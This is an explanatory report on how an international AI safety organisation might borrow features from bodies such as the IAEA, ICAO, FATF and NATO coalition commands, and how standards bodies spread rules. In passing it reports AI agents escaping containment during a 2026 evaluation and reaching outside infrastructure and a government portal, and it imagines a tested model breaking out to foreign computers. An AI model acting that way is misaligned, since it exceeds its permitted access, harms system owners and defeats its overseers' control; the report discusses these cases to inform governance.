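# International AI safety organisations: which features of existing multilateral bodies could serve as templates

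## What would an international AI safety organisation do, and which bodies are proposed as templates?

An international artificial intelligence (AI) safety organisation is a proposed body through which governments would jointly manage the dangers of the most capable AI systems, such as their use in cyberattacks or weapons development, serious accidents, and the loss of human control over them. Governments have already founded several AI bodies, including a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN) and national institutes that test new models, but no international body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work. *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) works inside the facilities that handle nuclear material.

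People who design such an organisation usually start from a template, meaning an existing body, or one feature of it, that serves as the pattern for the new one. The IAEA is the template politicians mention most readily, and the idea still has support. During the UN General Assembly in September 2026, 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission, published a declaration. They asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and to explore an institution that could set standards, permit verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026). The United States and China, whose companies lead the field, did not sign, nor did Britain, France or Italy.

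Even the two organisers leaned towards different templates. President Stubb of Finland preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan just because of its UN label. Prime Minister Støre of Norway looked to the G7 and G20, informal groups of large economies that he found more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. In a November speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, backed by independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

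### The five jobs

Proposals use different terms for the work, but five jobs recur: assessing the science, setting standards, checking compliance, doing joint research and responding to incidents.

Assessing the science matters because governments that see a danger differently seldom agree on a remedy. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose volunteer scientists review published research and report what it supports without prescribing policy. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reports that 234 scientists from 66 states wrote one recent IPCC assessment, drawing on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison in 2023.

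A standard turns a general aim, such as testing dangerous models before release, into something an engineer can do and a regulator can check. Without a common standard, national rules quickly diverge. In 2024, according to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the United States required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a training run), while the European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵, a tenth of the US figure. Proposals for a standard-setting body often use two templates, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets safety rules for air travel, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of governments that sets rules against money laundering.

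Compliance checks range from mild to intrusive. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. ICAO and FATF go further and examine whether a country's laws and regulators meet the standard. An international inspectorate goes further still by sending staff to check on site whether states and companies keep the rules. For AI, inspectors might visit large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect more intrusive monitoring to be harder to agree on.

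In joint research, states pool money, computers and scientists to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The case for pooling is that safety research is a public good, so each company or state has reason to spend too little on it. Proposals for a shared laboratory use CERN, the European particle physics organisation, and ITER, the international fusion project, as templates.

Incident response means warning other governments, sharing the facts and coordinating countermeasures. This job became much less hypothetical in 2026. In July, agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped containment during an evaluation at OpenAI, an American company, and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a government health statistics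 portal, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* recounts. An Australian review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, but an American company's test had still reached a foreign government's system.

### How states build an international organisation

A formal international organisation usually has four parts. A founding treaty, agreed by the members, sets out its purpose, powers and duties. An assembly of all members meets periodically, often once a year, to settle broad policy. A smaller board handles business between meetings. A secretariat of permanent staff serves the member states by preparing decisions and carrying them out.

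The importance of each part varies between bodies. The IAEA's Board of Governors, rather than its yearly General Conference, continuously oversees the agency's work. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman recommended the same arrangement for an AI agency. ICAO has a 36-member Council for its technical work. In the UN, the 15-member Security Council holds enforcement power, while the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, controls the budget.

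Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, distinguish formal organisations, such as the World Health Organization (WHO), from treaty secretariats with a narrow supporting role and from informal groups such as the G7, which have no founding treaty. Julia Morse, a political scientist who wrote a chapter of the Microsoft volume, counts 66 treaty-based organisations in 1945 and 313 by the end of the Cold War. Since then the number of formal organisations has stagnated, while the number of informal ones has more than doubled to nearly 150. Many favourite templates for AI, including the IAEA, ICAO and CERN, therefore come from a period when governments were more willing to sign treaties than they are today.

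All of these forms depend on consent, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and no world police force enforces it. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Keohane, Morse argues that states join anyway because an organisation gives them better information about each other, gives them more to lose by breaking rules, and makes cooperation easier. In practice, the inducement has differed for each successful body. States without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspection partly because it gave them access to civilian nuclear technology. Governments work to get off FATF's public lists of deficient countries because foreign banks impose costs and delays on clients from those countries. When the inducement is too weak, formal powers do not help much. In 1993 the IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council for refusing a special inspection, and the Council called on North Korea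 to comply but took no significant punitive action for years.

Consent is a further difficulty for AI because the private companies that build and own the most capable models, known as frontier developers, are not parties to treaties. An agreement among governments provides access to a model only where national law or a contract obliges its owner to grant it, so a feature that works well between states may not work with these companies.

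### Two classifications from 2023

The current debate took shape in 2023. In the middle of that year, academics, companies and public figures, including the Pope and the UN Secretary-General, called for an "IAEA for AI", according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). France and Canada had already envisaged an AI panel modelled on the IPCC in 2018. Two works from 2023 organised the scattered suggestions into categories that later authors still use.

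Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions, along with 35 existing or past bodies that authors commonly invoke and 24 that they rarely do. They sorted all of these by function into seven models:

- **Scientific consensus-building:** experts give governments a shared account of a problem and stop short of telling them what to do.
- **Political consensus-building and norm-setting:** states talk their way towards a common position, in the G7, for example, or at the yearly climate conferences.
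- **Coordination of policy and regulation:** an organisation aligns national rules and helps states put them into effect.
- **Enforcement of standards or restrictions:** an organisation tries to stop dangerous products or activities, by means of licences, export controls or inspections. Most calls for an "IAEA for AI" belong here.
- **Stabilisation and emergency response:** an organisation watches for threats to stability, gives warning and coordinates the reaction.
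- **International joint research:** states run a scientific project together. A few authors would also give the project a monopoly, on the pattern of the 1946 Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal to place all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority.
- **Distribution of benefits and access:** an organisation brings a technology to people who would otherwise go without, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does.

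Ho and colleagues started with eight functions that international governance of AI might need and grouped them into four hypothetical institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would acquire or develop advanced systems and give underserved countries access to them. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them large computing resources and models obtained by agreement with developers. Several members of the group worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI. They doubted that the Collaborative could spread useful systems without also spreading dangerous ones, and they left open whether the Safety Project was the best use of scarce researchers.

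The two schemes overlap a good deal, and the five jobs are roughly what they have in common when the aim is safety. Two of the seven models are not separate jobs. Political consensus-building is how states agree to do any of the work. Distribution of benefits is better understood as an inducement, and Ho and colleagues suggest making access to AI technology conditional on joining a safety regime.

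Of the proposed functions, incident response had the least design work behind it in 2023. Ho and colleagues proposed no institution for it, and Maas and Villalobos found few proposals for one and hardly any criticism of them. The 2026 incidents have since made it the most pressing function.

| Job | Bodies proposed as templates | A proposal for AI | Main difficulty that critics raise |
|---|---|---|---|
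| Assessing the science | IPCC; its counterpart for biodiversity (IPBES); the ozone treaty's scientific panel | Commission on Frontier AI | Thin research base, political pressure, limited access to company data |
| Setting standards | ICAO; International Maritime Organization (IMO); FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standards take longer to write than models take to change |
| Checking compliance | IAEA; Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW); the country reviews of FATF and ICAO | International Agency for Artificial Intelligence, with on-site inspections and checks built into chips | States fear for their secrets, and intrusive inspection is hard to negotiate |
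| Doing joint research | CERN; ITER; International Space Station | AI Safety Project | Developers may refuse access, and the project may draw safety staff away from them |
| Responding to incidents | Financial Stability Board (FSB); WHO emergency declarations; the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents; Interpol's red notices | Geotechnology Stability Board | A coordinated response may come too late |

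### Borrowing a feature

No body in the table does all five jobs, which is one reason few specialists now want to copy any of them whole, with its treaty, membership, voting rules and mandate. The alternative is to borrow individual features and work out what each needs in order to work elsewhere. Microsoft took this view after a workshop with experts on six of the usual templates, concluding that the question should be which governance functions AI needs, not which institution AI governance most resembles. As an AI company, Microsoft has an interest in the answer, but scholars without that stake have reached similar conclusions.

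An AI safety organisation could copy the IAEA's advisory missions without copying its safeguards. Safeguards, the agency's best-known feature, are the declarations and inspections it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Ian Stewart, whose criticism Maas and Villalobos summarise, argues that AI systems do not lend themselves to safeguards of that kind. He points instead to the advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulation is.

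Robert Trager and colleagues similarly drew on ICAO and FATF in a 2023 proposal. An international organisation would certify countries and leave the oversight of companies to national regulators, while member states would impose trade barriers on uncertified countries. One advantage is that foreign inspectors would not need to see a company's secrets. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes IAEA-style audits to settle contested cases and mechanisms built into AI chips for routine verification. It cautions that international agreements are hard to enforce during geopolitical tension.

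Features of existing bodies are hard to borrow separately because they depend on one another. IAEA inspection came with a bargain over access to technology, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty backs it. ICAO, the IMO and FATF have no such non-proliferation regime behind them, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An AI safety organisation that copied the inspections without the bargain would give states little reason to admit inspectors.

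A template can be worth studying even if it fits AI poorly. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and finds that authors often use the comparison in ways that do not depend on the two technologies being alike, sometimes as a warning. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and one group in the review infers that rivals will see any AI plan that locks in one country's lead the same way.

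### A new body, an old one, or national law

Maas and Villalobos describe five approaches to the global governance of AI, which reduce to three: relying on national laws that have effects abroad, using or adapting existing international bodies, and founding a new one.

The best argument for national law is speed. A few countries host the leading developers and make the essential chips, so a rule in one of them can take effect worldwide. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company could not verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A treaty body would be unlikely to act that fast. But the episode is also the best argument against relying on national law alone. Accascina notes that the White House decided on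 both the suspension and the later release to about a hundred American institutions, while people in other countries had no part in either decision.

Governments have often preferred to extend existing bodies, which already have members, staff and procedures, rather than create new ones. FATF began in 1989 with money laundering and later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons proliferation, without a treaty at any stage. World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written by a largely Chinese group with some foreign academics, proposes putting the UN at the centre of the system. But disputes within an existing body carry over into its new work. When the General Assembly created its AI panel and a yearly dialogue in August 2025, the United States objected to intergovernmental bodies exerting "undue influence" over the governance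 of AI, according to UN News' *L'ONU crée deux mécanismes pour promouvoir la coopération en matière de gouvernance* (2025).

The main argument for a new body is that its founders could shape its mandate and hire its staff around the technical features of advanced AI. Accascina adds that arrangements between the leading companies and their home governments are becoming established now, and that once in place they will be easier to extend than to replace. Opponents reply that governments do not agree on the risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* answers that the key states do broadly agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. The more serious objection is that an AI body would spend decades behind the technology if it grew as slowly as the IAEA, which opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, and gained its stronger verification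 powers only in 1997.

The routes can be combined, and the signatories of September 2026 asked for two of them at once. Any plan seems to need national law, because that is what can compel a company. The case for a new body is weak for setting standards, since international standards organisations already work on AI, but much stronger for checking compliance, since there is no existing staff of AI inspectors to adapt.

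## How do coalition forces arrange command, and could joint AI safety teams copy them?

There is no international staff of AI inspectors or incident responders, so a new AI safety organisation would probably begin with people on loan from national governments. Armed forces have long lent units to one another under detailed written rules. A coalition force consists of units from several states that work together on one task but remain national units. Its rules cover matters that an AI team would also have to settle, such as who may assign tasks to borrowed personnel and when their government may recall them.

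### Levels of authority

Within one country's army, a general can order a battalion to attack, move its soldiers to other units, punish them and send them home. A general who leads a coalition can do only some of this with a foreign battalion. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) divides command into levels so that a government can hand over some powers and keep the rest. *AJP-01*, NATO's most senior doctrine manual, defines these levels roughly as follows.

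| Level | What the holder may do | Who holds it over a borrowed unit |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Give any order, in operations and administration alike, including on discipline | Always the home state |
| Operational command | Set missions, deploy the unit and reassign its parts | The coalition commander, if the home state agrees |
| Operational control | Direct the unit on specific missions, usually within limits of function, time or place, without splitting it up | The coalition commander, as the normal minimum |
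| Tactical control | Direct the unit's movements in detail for one task | An officer further down |

A fifth level, tactical command, lies between the last two and covers assigning tasks within a mission that a higher authority has set.

Suppose Norway lends a battalion to a coalition for six months of patrols in one province. With operational control, the coalition commander could choose which roads the battalion patrols and on which days. With operational command, the commander could also detach one of its companies and attach it to another force. The commander could not punish a Norwegian soldier or replace the battalion's colonel under either level of authority.

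Governments never hand over full command. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025), each state sets the conditions of function, time and place on which it transfers authority, and its soldiers stay under its own disciplinary rules. This is partly for legal reasons, since soldiers abroad must still obey their own national law, and partly for political ones, since a government has to answer at home for what its soldiers do and how many of them die. There is also a practical reason to keep units whole, because a contingent often depends on its own supplies and internal support and may stop working if it is split up.

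Every multinational force has two chains of command. One runs from the contingents to the coalition commander, and the other runs from each contingent to its own capital. The coalition commander can delegate to subordinate officers only the authority that states have transferred to the coalition.

Even this limited transfer goes further than most cooperation between governments. NATO describes six degrees of working together: coexistence, consultation, deconfliction, coordination, cooperation and coalition. Partners who cooperate may make some decisions jointly, but each keeps its full authority. They give a defined part of it to a single authority only in a coalition. National AI institutes that run the same test on the same model by an agreed method are cooperating at most on this scale, because nobody can direct them all, and they would have to accept a director to copy coalition command.

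### Three command structures

States that agree to pool authority still have to decide who will exercise it. The U.S. Army's *The Army in Multinational Operations* (2024) describes three basic command structures (lead nation, integrated and parallel) and a combination of lead nation and parallel.

In a lead nation structure, one country's authority comes first, usually because that country supplies the most troops and resources. The other countries send liaison officers, and often deputies and planners, to its headquarters. The manual's example is the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, where the United States was the largest of 50 contributors. MIWG, a multinational working group on coalition planning, concluded that the lead nation must at least provide the overall framework for command.

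An integrated structure has one commander and a staff drawn from all the members, mixed together through several levels of the command. NATO's permanent headquarters in Europe work this way. In the Allied Rapid Reaction Corps, one of NATO's deployable headquarters, Britain provides 60 per cent of the staff and 15 partner nations provide the rest, with an American brigadier general in charge of operations. The corps has features of a lead nation structure too, so a real command can combine the manual's categories. Integration also takes time. The combined American and South Korean command, another of the manual's examples, developed over years of cooperation.

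A parallel structure has no overall commander. The leaders of each force command their own troops and coordinate with one another. The coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 came close to this. General Norman Schwarzkopf commanded the American and other Western forces, Prince Khalid bin Sultan of Saudi Arabia commanded the Arab ones, and a coordination centre linked the two headquarters. Because the United States also led the Western side, the arrangement was strictly a mixture of lead-nation and parallel command. The U.S. Army likes the purely parallel form least because nobody can settle a disagreement, but it allows states that could never accept each other's orders to take part.

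NATO has a legal tool called coordinating authority for situations in which nobody can give orders. A commander who holds it may require the parties to consult one another but may not compel them to agree. If discussion fails, the commander refers the dispute to a higher authority. When the parties are states that share no superior, the dispute goes back to their capitals.

Mixing nations has drawbacks even under a single commander. *Team Production on the Battlefield*, an economic study of ISAF, found less military support activity, including fewer aid projects, and more insurgent violence where different countries were responsible for the two sides of a boundary, or where one country held a higher level of command and another held the level below it. A team of twenty people testing a model in one building would have no provincial boundaries, but it would have a similar division if one country's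 staff handled all the cyberattack tests and another's handled all the biological ones. A danger that fell between the two subjects could then go unexamined.

### National caveats in Afghanistan

In the spring of 2006, a Norwegian reconstruction team in Meymana, a city in north-western Afghanistan, came under attack during a riot and called for help. Other troops from ISAF, the NATO-led coalition, were nearby, but its command could not send them because the troops' governments had forbidden it, according to *NATO at War* (2014), the first chapter of a book by political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman.

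A national caveat limits what a coalition commander may order a contributed unit to do. Some caveats rule out a region or a type of operation, and others forbid troops to fire unless they are fired on. Many require the senior officer to consult the home government before acting. In Afghanistan, each contingent had an officer who held the "red card", the right to tell the coalition that their country could not or would not take part in an operation.

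*Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2011) examines why some armies arrived with many caveats and others with few. It draws on interviews with about 85 senior officials and officers, more than 30 of them Canadian, and compares Canada, France and Germany in detail up to 2009. Senior NATO generals put the number of known caveats at between 50 and 80. There were also unwritten caveats, which more than one senior commander called "insidious". Nobody knew how many of these there were, because commanders often discovered them only when a contingent refused an order. Some units also held back on their own initiative to avoid a political row at home.

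Saideman and Auerswald propose that caveats depend first on the type of government. Where several parties govern together, the least enthusiastic one can demand conditions before it agrees to send troops, and those conditions become caveats. They are hard to remove because all the parties have to agree again. A president, or a prime minister whose party governs alone, can decide without such a bargain, so the caveats depend on that leader. Leaders whose experience had taught them to care most about results imposed few limits, while leaders who cared most about how their troops behaved imposed more.

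The study's comparison of the 16 countries with more than 500 troops in Afghanistan moderately supports this. Seven of the eight countries with multi-party governments had medium or tight restrictions, with Denmark the exception. Of the other eight, only Australia, Romania and Spain still had them by 2009. But one of the seven is Turkey, where a single party had held a majority since 2002, before most of the events in the study. The researchers also had to judge tightness from interviews, press accounts and the few documents they could obtain, because many countries keep their rules secret. Their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan* (Auerswald and Saideman, 2014), draws on more than 250 interviews and finds the same difference between the two types of government.

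An AI safety organisation should not forbid caveats, because a ban would drive away any members that agreed to join only because they could attach conditions. Saideman (2009) thought that the caveats in Afghanistan reflected profound differences between NATO countries over the use of force, and better drafting cannot remove such differences. The organisation can instead require members to declare their caveats in writing before work begins, since the caveats that most surprised commanders in Afghanistan were those that no government had declared. NATO's early plan there allowed for known limits by letting nations opt in or out of particular missions.

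### Permission given in advance

When a national officer uses a red card to refuse an order, the coalition loses one contingent. If the officer has to call their government for instructions, the coalition loses time, which can be worse in an emergency. Governments can avoid the call by deciding beforehand what their officer may do.

NATO's North Atlantic Council, on which all member governments sit, issues a directive to carry out an agreed plan. Each contributing state then transfers its units, on its own conditions, to the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, who delegates authority to the commander in the field. Each government also tells its own senior officer in the field what its contingent may do. These national instructions largely determine how fast the force can act. Canada's instructions changed so much within a few years that comparing the earlier and later ones is a useful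 way to study this effect.

Until 2005, Canadian officers in Afghanistan needed permission from Ottawa for riskier operations. Major General Andrew Leslie, the deputy commander of ISAF in 2003, needed it for any operation with a significant chance of civilian damage, heavy casualties or the use of lethal force. Brigadier General Jocelyn Lacroix, who led the NATO effort in Kabul in the first half of 2004, needed it whenever there was reason to think that troops might face higher risk. Lacroix sometimes waited 24 hours or more for a reply, and on a few occasions he had to use another country's troops in the meantime.

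The requests may not have been worth the delay. Leslie recalled that Ottawa almost always approved them, often immediately. But Vanguard, a Canadian defence magazine, reports that another general, Peter Devlin, believed headquarters approved only about half of the requests to use special forces. If Devlin was right, having to ask was a real check on the more sensitive operations.

Lieutenant General Rick Hillier, a Canadian, commanded all of ISAF in 2004 but had little influence over the Canadian contingent, which answered to a Canadian colonel with strict national caveats. To overrule the colonel, Hillier had to ring Ottawa, and he often used other countries' troops instead.

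Hillier became head of the Canadian armed forces in 2005 and reversed the rule, letting officers act first and explain afterwards. The instructions to Brigadier General David Fraser, who led Canadian forces through heavy fighting in 2006, had four parts that another organisation could copy. A national directive on targets set an outer limit. Within it, Fraser had "full freedom to authorize and conduct operations as you see fit". He was to inform headquarters in advance whenever possible but did not have to wait for an answer. He had to ask before doing anything outside the limit. Fraser told Saideman and Auerswald that he never reached it.

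Two features of this case limit what others can learn from it. First, the new freedom depended on one person. Canada's elected leaders had left nearly all such decisions to the head of the armed forces, so the rules changed when Hillier took the post and could have changed back under his successor. Second, Canada gave the freedom to its own officers. A foreign commander who wanted Canadian troops quickly still depended on the Canadian officer's instructions, and a force of many contingents can act together only as fast as its slowest government allows.

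### A five-country test team

No multinational AI team has yet worked under rules of this kind, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose that Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States each lend four experts to a team that will spend six weeks testing an unreleased American model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Britain is the lead nation and provides the director, the building and the secure computers. Each government keeps paying its own experts.

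Before the test, each government signs a letter that transfers operational control of its four experts to the director. The letter specifies the model, the place, the closing date and any caveats. The director can then decide which attacks the Japanese experts attempt and on which day, but cannot move them to a second model or keep them past the closing date into a seventh week, because the letter permits neither. If Japan has lent its four experts as a crew that always works together, the director also needs Japan's consent to split them up.

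| Decision | The director | The expert's government |
|---|---|---|
| Which test to run this week | Decides | Has no say unless a caveat applies |
| Moving to another model or extending the loan | May ask | Decides |
| Refusing a task | Must find somebody else | Decides, through its red-card holder |
| Seeing results | Sees everything the team produces | Sees what the five governments agreed beforehand |
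| Pay and discipline | Has no power | Decides |
| Calling the expert home | May ask for notice | Decides |

Refusals would probably concern the most dangerous work. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) expect evaluators to need models deliberately trained to do harm, since an enemy might build the same thing. One of the five governments might well forbid its staff to help make such a model. Its red-card holder would then withdraw its four experts from the task, and the other sixteen would carry on. This works only if at least two countries have sent people with each essential skill. Otherwise a single caveat could stop the test, much as caveats stopped the rescue at Meymana.

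Military practice offers little guidance on how a joint team should share its test results. Under the ordinary two chains of command, each expert would report to the director and also to a government at home. A soldier's report home mostly concerns the contingent's own safety and conduct, but a report on an AI test could contain a company's trade secrets or a working method of attack. Zelikow and colleagues want the evaluating body to protect a developer's secrets from its competitors and to stay at arm's length from all the countries' regulators, while still giving them relevant information. The five governments would therefore need a separate agreement on information. It might require the team to keep the raw records on its own machines and send the same summary to all five governments simultaneously. Without such an agreement, the developer would have good reason to refuse the team access.

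Any government can legally recall its experts at any time, because none has given up full command. The director can ask for notice and make sure the team keeps its methods and records when people leave. The American government would have a further power that the other four lack, because it also has authority over the company that owns the model. An order like the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, issued in the third week of the test, would leave the director able to use only four of the twenty experts. Zelikow and colleagues had already warned that American security laws, such as arms export controls, were bound to obstruct multinational work. Washington would have to exempt the team in writing before the test began.

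Suppose that in the fourth week the model breaks out of the test environment and reaches computers in another country. The director wants to stop the test, cut the connection, preserve the evidence and warn the owners of the affected computers. Under rules like Canada's before 2005, the five experts would each phone their capital, and the team would wait until all five had answered. Under rules like Fraser's, the letters would already allow the director to take these four steps at once and report them afterwards. Other steps, such as naming the developer in public or entering a computer in a country outside the team, would still need approval. The letters could not give the director the power to switch off the developer's own copies of the model, which would again require national law or a contract.

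Governments might hesitate to sign such letters, because they would be trusting a foreign director with decisions that Canada, for several years, did not trust its own generals to make. But the powers are narrow and mostly consist of stopping things, and a mistaken order to stop a test does far less harm than a mistaken order to attack. Governments should therefore find it easier to give advance permission here than in war, provided they settle the list before an incident.

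### Why would rivals join?

The five countries in the example are allies, but the two that matter most for advanced AI, the United States and China, are rivals. The best-known argument that a coalition could include both comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Its governance team has proposed an international agreement, probably led by those two countries, to halt the advance of AI until people can safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers the objection that rivals would never cooperate on this.

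The essay argues that the United States and China ought to cooperate against superintelligence because it would threaten every state, and past rivals have united against threats greater and more urgent than their own quarrels. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry when Persia invaded Greece. Britain and France fought on the same side in the Crimea 39 years after the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany attacked it. China's Nationalists and Communists interrupted a civil war to fight Japan. The essay adds that deterrence cannot work, because some companies and governments believe so strongly in the rewards of winning the race that no threat would stop them.

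The essay acknowledges the possible objection that the threat is not clear, not external and not something a coalition can defeat. It replies that the threat will become clearer with time, hopefully early enough, and that a data centre full of machine geniuses would be rather like a hostile foreign country. It also grants that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. That is less of a problem for a plan meant to buy time for research, and the Allies designed the post-war financial system at Bretton Woods while they were still fighting.

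The concession about clarity weakens the essay's argument more than the essay acknowledges. The essay's examples are all coalitions that did form, so they show that rivals can unite but are little evidence of how often they do. Even in the strongest example, the rivals at first failed to unite. The Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in August 1939, when the German threat was already plain to much of Europe, and changed sides only when Germany invaded it in June 1941. If governments wait for the equivalent of an invasion before they unite against superintelligence, they will probably be too late, by MIRI's own account of the danger.

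Unlike the Greek cities, which could not hope to own the Persian army, each member of an AI coalition could also hope to own the most powerful AI. Each would be giving up that chance on the promise that the others were doing the same. A member could cheat by building, possibly in secret, the AI that the coalition existed to prevent. The coalition would therefore need some way to check on its own members, which most wartime alliances did not need.

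However, governments may have broader motives for joining than the essay assumes. In a reply to MIRI's essay on the web forum LessWrong, a reader pointed out that governments could fear advanced AI even if they didn't expect anyone to lose control of it, because an AI that obeys its owner perfectly is still terrifying if the owner is an enemy. The reader hoped that the United States and China would keep the technology from countries further behind, as the United States and Russia did with nuclear weapons. That coalition is easier to imagine, but it would leave the two leaders racing each other, which is the danger MIRI most wants to remove.

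*The Coalition* explains why coalitions form but does not discuss how they are commanded. In one of its examples, the United States and Iran both fought the Islamic State in Iraq, but Iran ran a parallel campaign. In another, the Soviet Union never placed its armies under the Western Allies' supreme commander. Serious rivals tend to keep separate commands when they unite, so a coalition that included China would probably have a parallel structure. American and Chinese teams would each test their own country's models and exchange findings through a joint centre. They could pass on warnings, but neither side could direct the other's testers or check for itself whether the other's findings were complete.

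Zelikow and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, start instead with partners who already trust each other. They are mainly concerned with hostile states or criminal groups that have advanced AI, although they also want governments to study the loss of control over an AI system. They propose a small inner circle built on the American and British AI safety institutes, which had already begun joint work on unreleased models. It would assess threats and develop countermeasures, leaving regulation to national governments. They would not automatically admit all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, because that alliance developed for a different task. They would surround the inner circle with a wider group of countries that supply chips and other essentials.

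Their case for a coalition rests partly on staffing, because the best AI researchers come from many countries and enough of them have to believe that the work makes more than one country safer. Their case also rests on scepticism about the arms control treaties that inspire many other proposals. Companies, not governments, control the technology, and universal agreements such as the ban on biological weapons have a discouraging record. The United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement.

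Neither proposal specifies levels of command, but the two would need different ones. The inner circle proposed by Zelikow and colleagues could adopt a lead nation or an integrated structure, and would operate roughly like the five-country team. It would be much easier to start than MIRI's coalition but would do much less to address a race with China. Beijing might also see an allied programme that trains deliberately harmful models as a threat in itself.

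The two designs could coexist. Zelikow and colleagues would welcome China into the wider suppliers' group if it founded an AI safety institute, and they point out that allies who share nuclear defence work also belong to the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group. But the wider group would not give any member operational control over another. If an incident began in a Chinese laboratory, the allied team would know only what Beijing chose to report and what the allies' intelligence services could find out.

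## How do standards bodies get states and companies to follow common rules?

Testers from five allied countries can agree on a method, but their agreement does not bind other countries or companies outside the test. Three existing systems have each solved part of the problem of getting outsiders to follow the same rules. Industrial standards spread because customers and laws require them. Aviation rules spread because airlines need permission to land abroad, and rules against money laundering spread because banks are wary of countries that an international body has publicly criticised.

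### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for products from freight containers to batteries. Both are private organisations with one member per country, and each member has one vote. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, is the most active international group in the field, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). Experts, many of whom work for companies, write the drafts, but only the national members vote on them.

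An ISO standard goes through up to six stages.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A member suggests a new standard | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote agree, and at least four or five of them promise experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes a draft | The group considers the draft ready |
| Committee | National members comment on the draft | Consensus; a committee may skip this stage |
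| Enquiry | National members vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes are against |
| Approval | Members vote on the final text over eight weeks | The same thresholds; ISO skips this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes |
| Publication | ISO releases the standard, usually for a fee | |

Participating members are those that have undertaken to work on the subject. The limit on votes against is often harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement. If only participating members vote, with 22 in favour and ten against, the draft has more than two-thirds support but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A sizeable minority can therefore block a standard, although no single country can.

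ISO lets a committee plan for 18, 24 or 36 months to develop a standard, and it usually takes about three years. Committees typically revise a standard every five years, though they can start sooner. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* considers this slow for AI. It adds that ISO and IEC wait for members to propose topics instead of setting their own agenda, and that a paywall keeps many people from reading the standards.

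ISO standards are voluntary unless a customer requires them by contract or a government writes them into law. Many manufacturers buy only from suppliers certified under ISO 9001, the quality management standard. Independent auditors issue the certificates after examining a supplier's procedures. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published a comparable standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for organisations that develop or use AI. World Trade Organization rules encourage governments to write standards into law by requiring them to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

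Microsoft wants AI governance to develop in the same order, starting with industry standards and then building national regulation and international agreements on them. The European Union has tried a similar approach, but the standards came late.

### Europe's late AI standards

Since 1985, many EU product laws have stated only the essential requirements and left the technical detail to European standards. The European Commission described the procedure in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for a standard. Their experts write it, and the Commission checks it against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it meets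 the matching legal requirements. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show that it complies in some other way.

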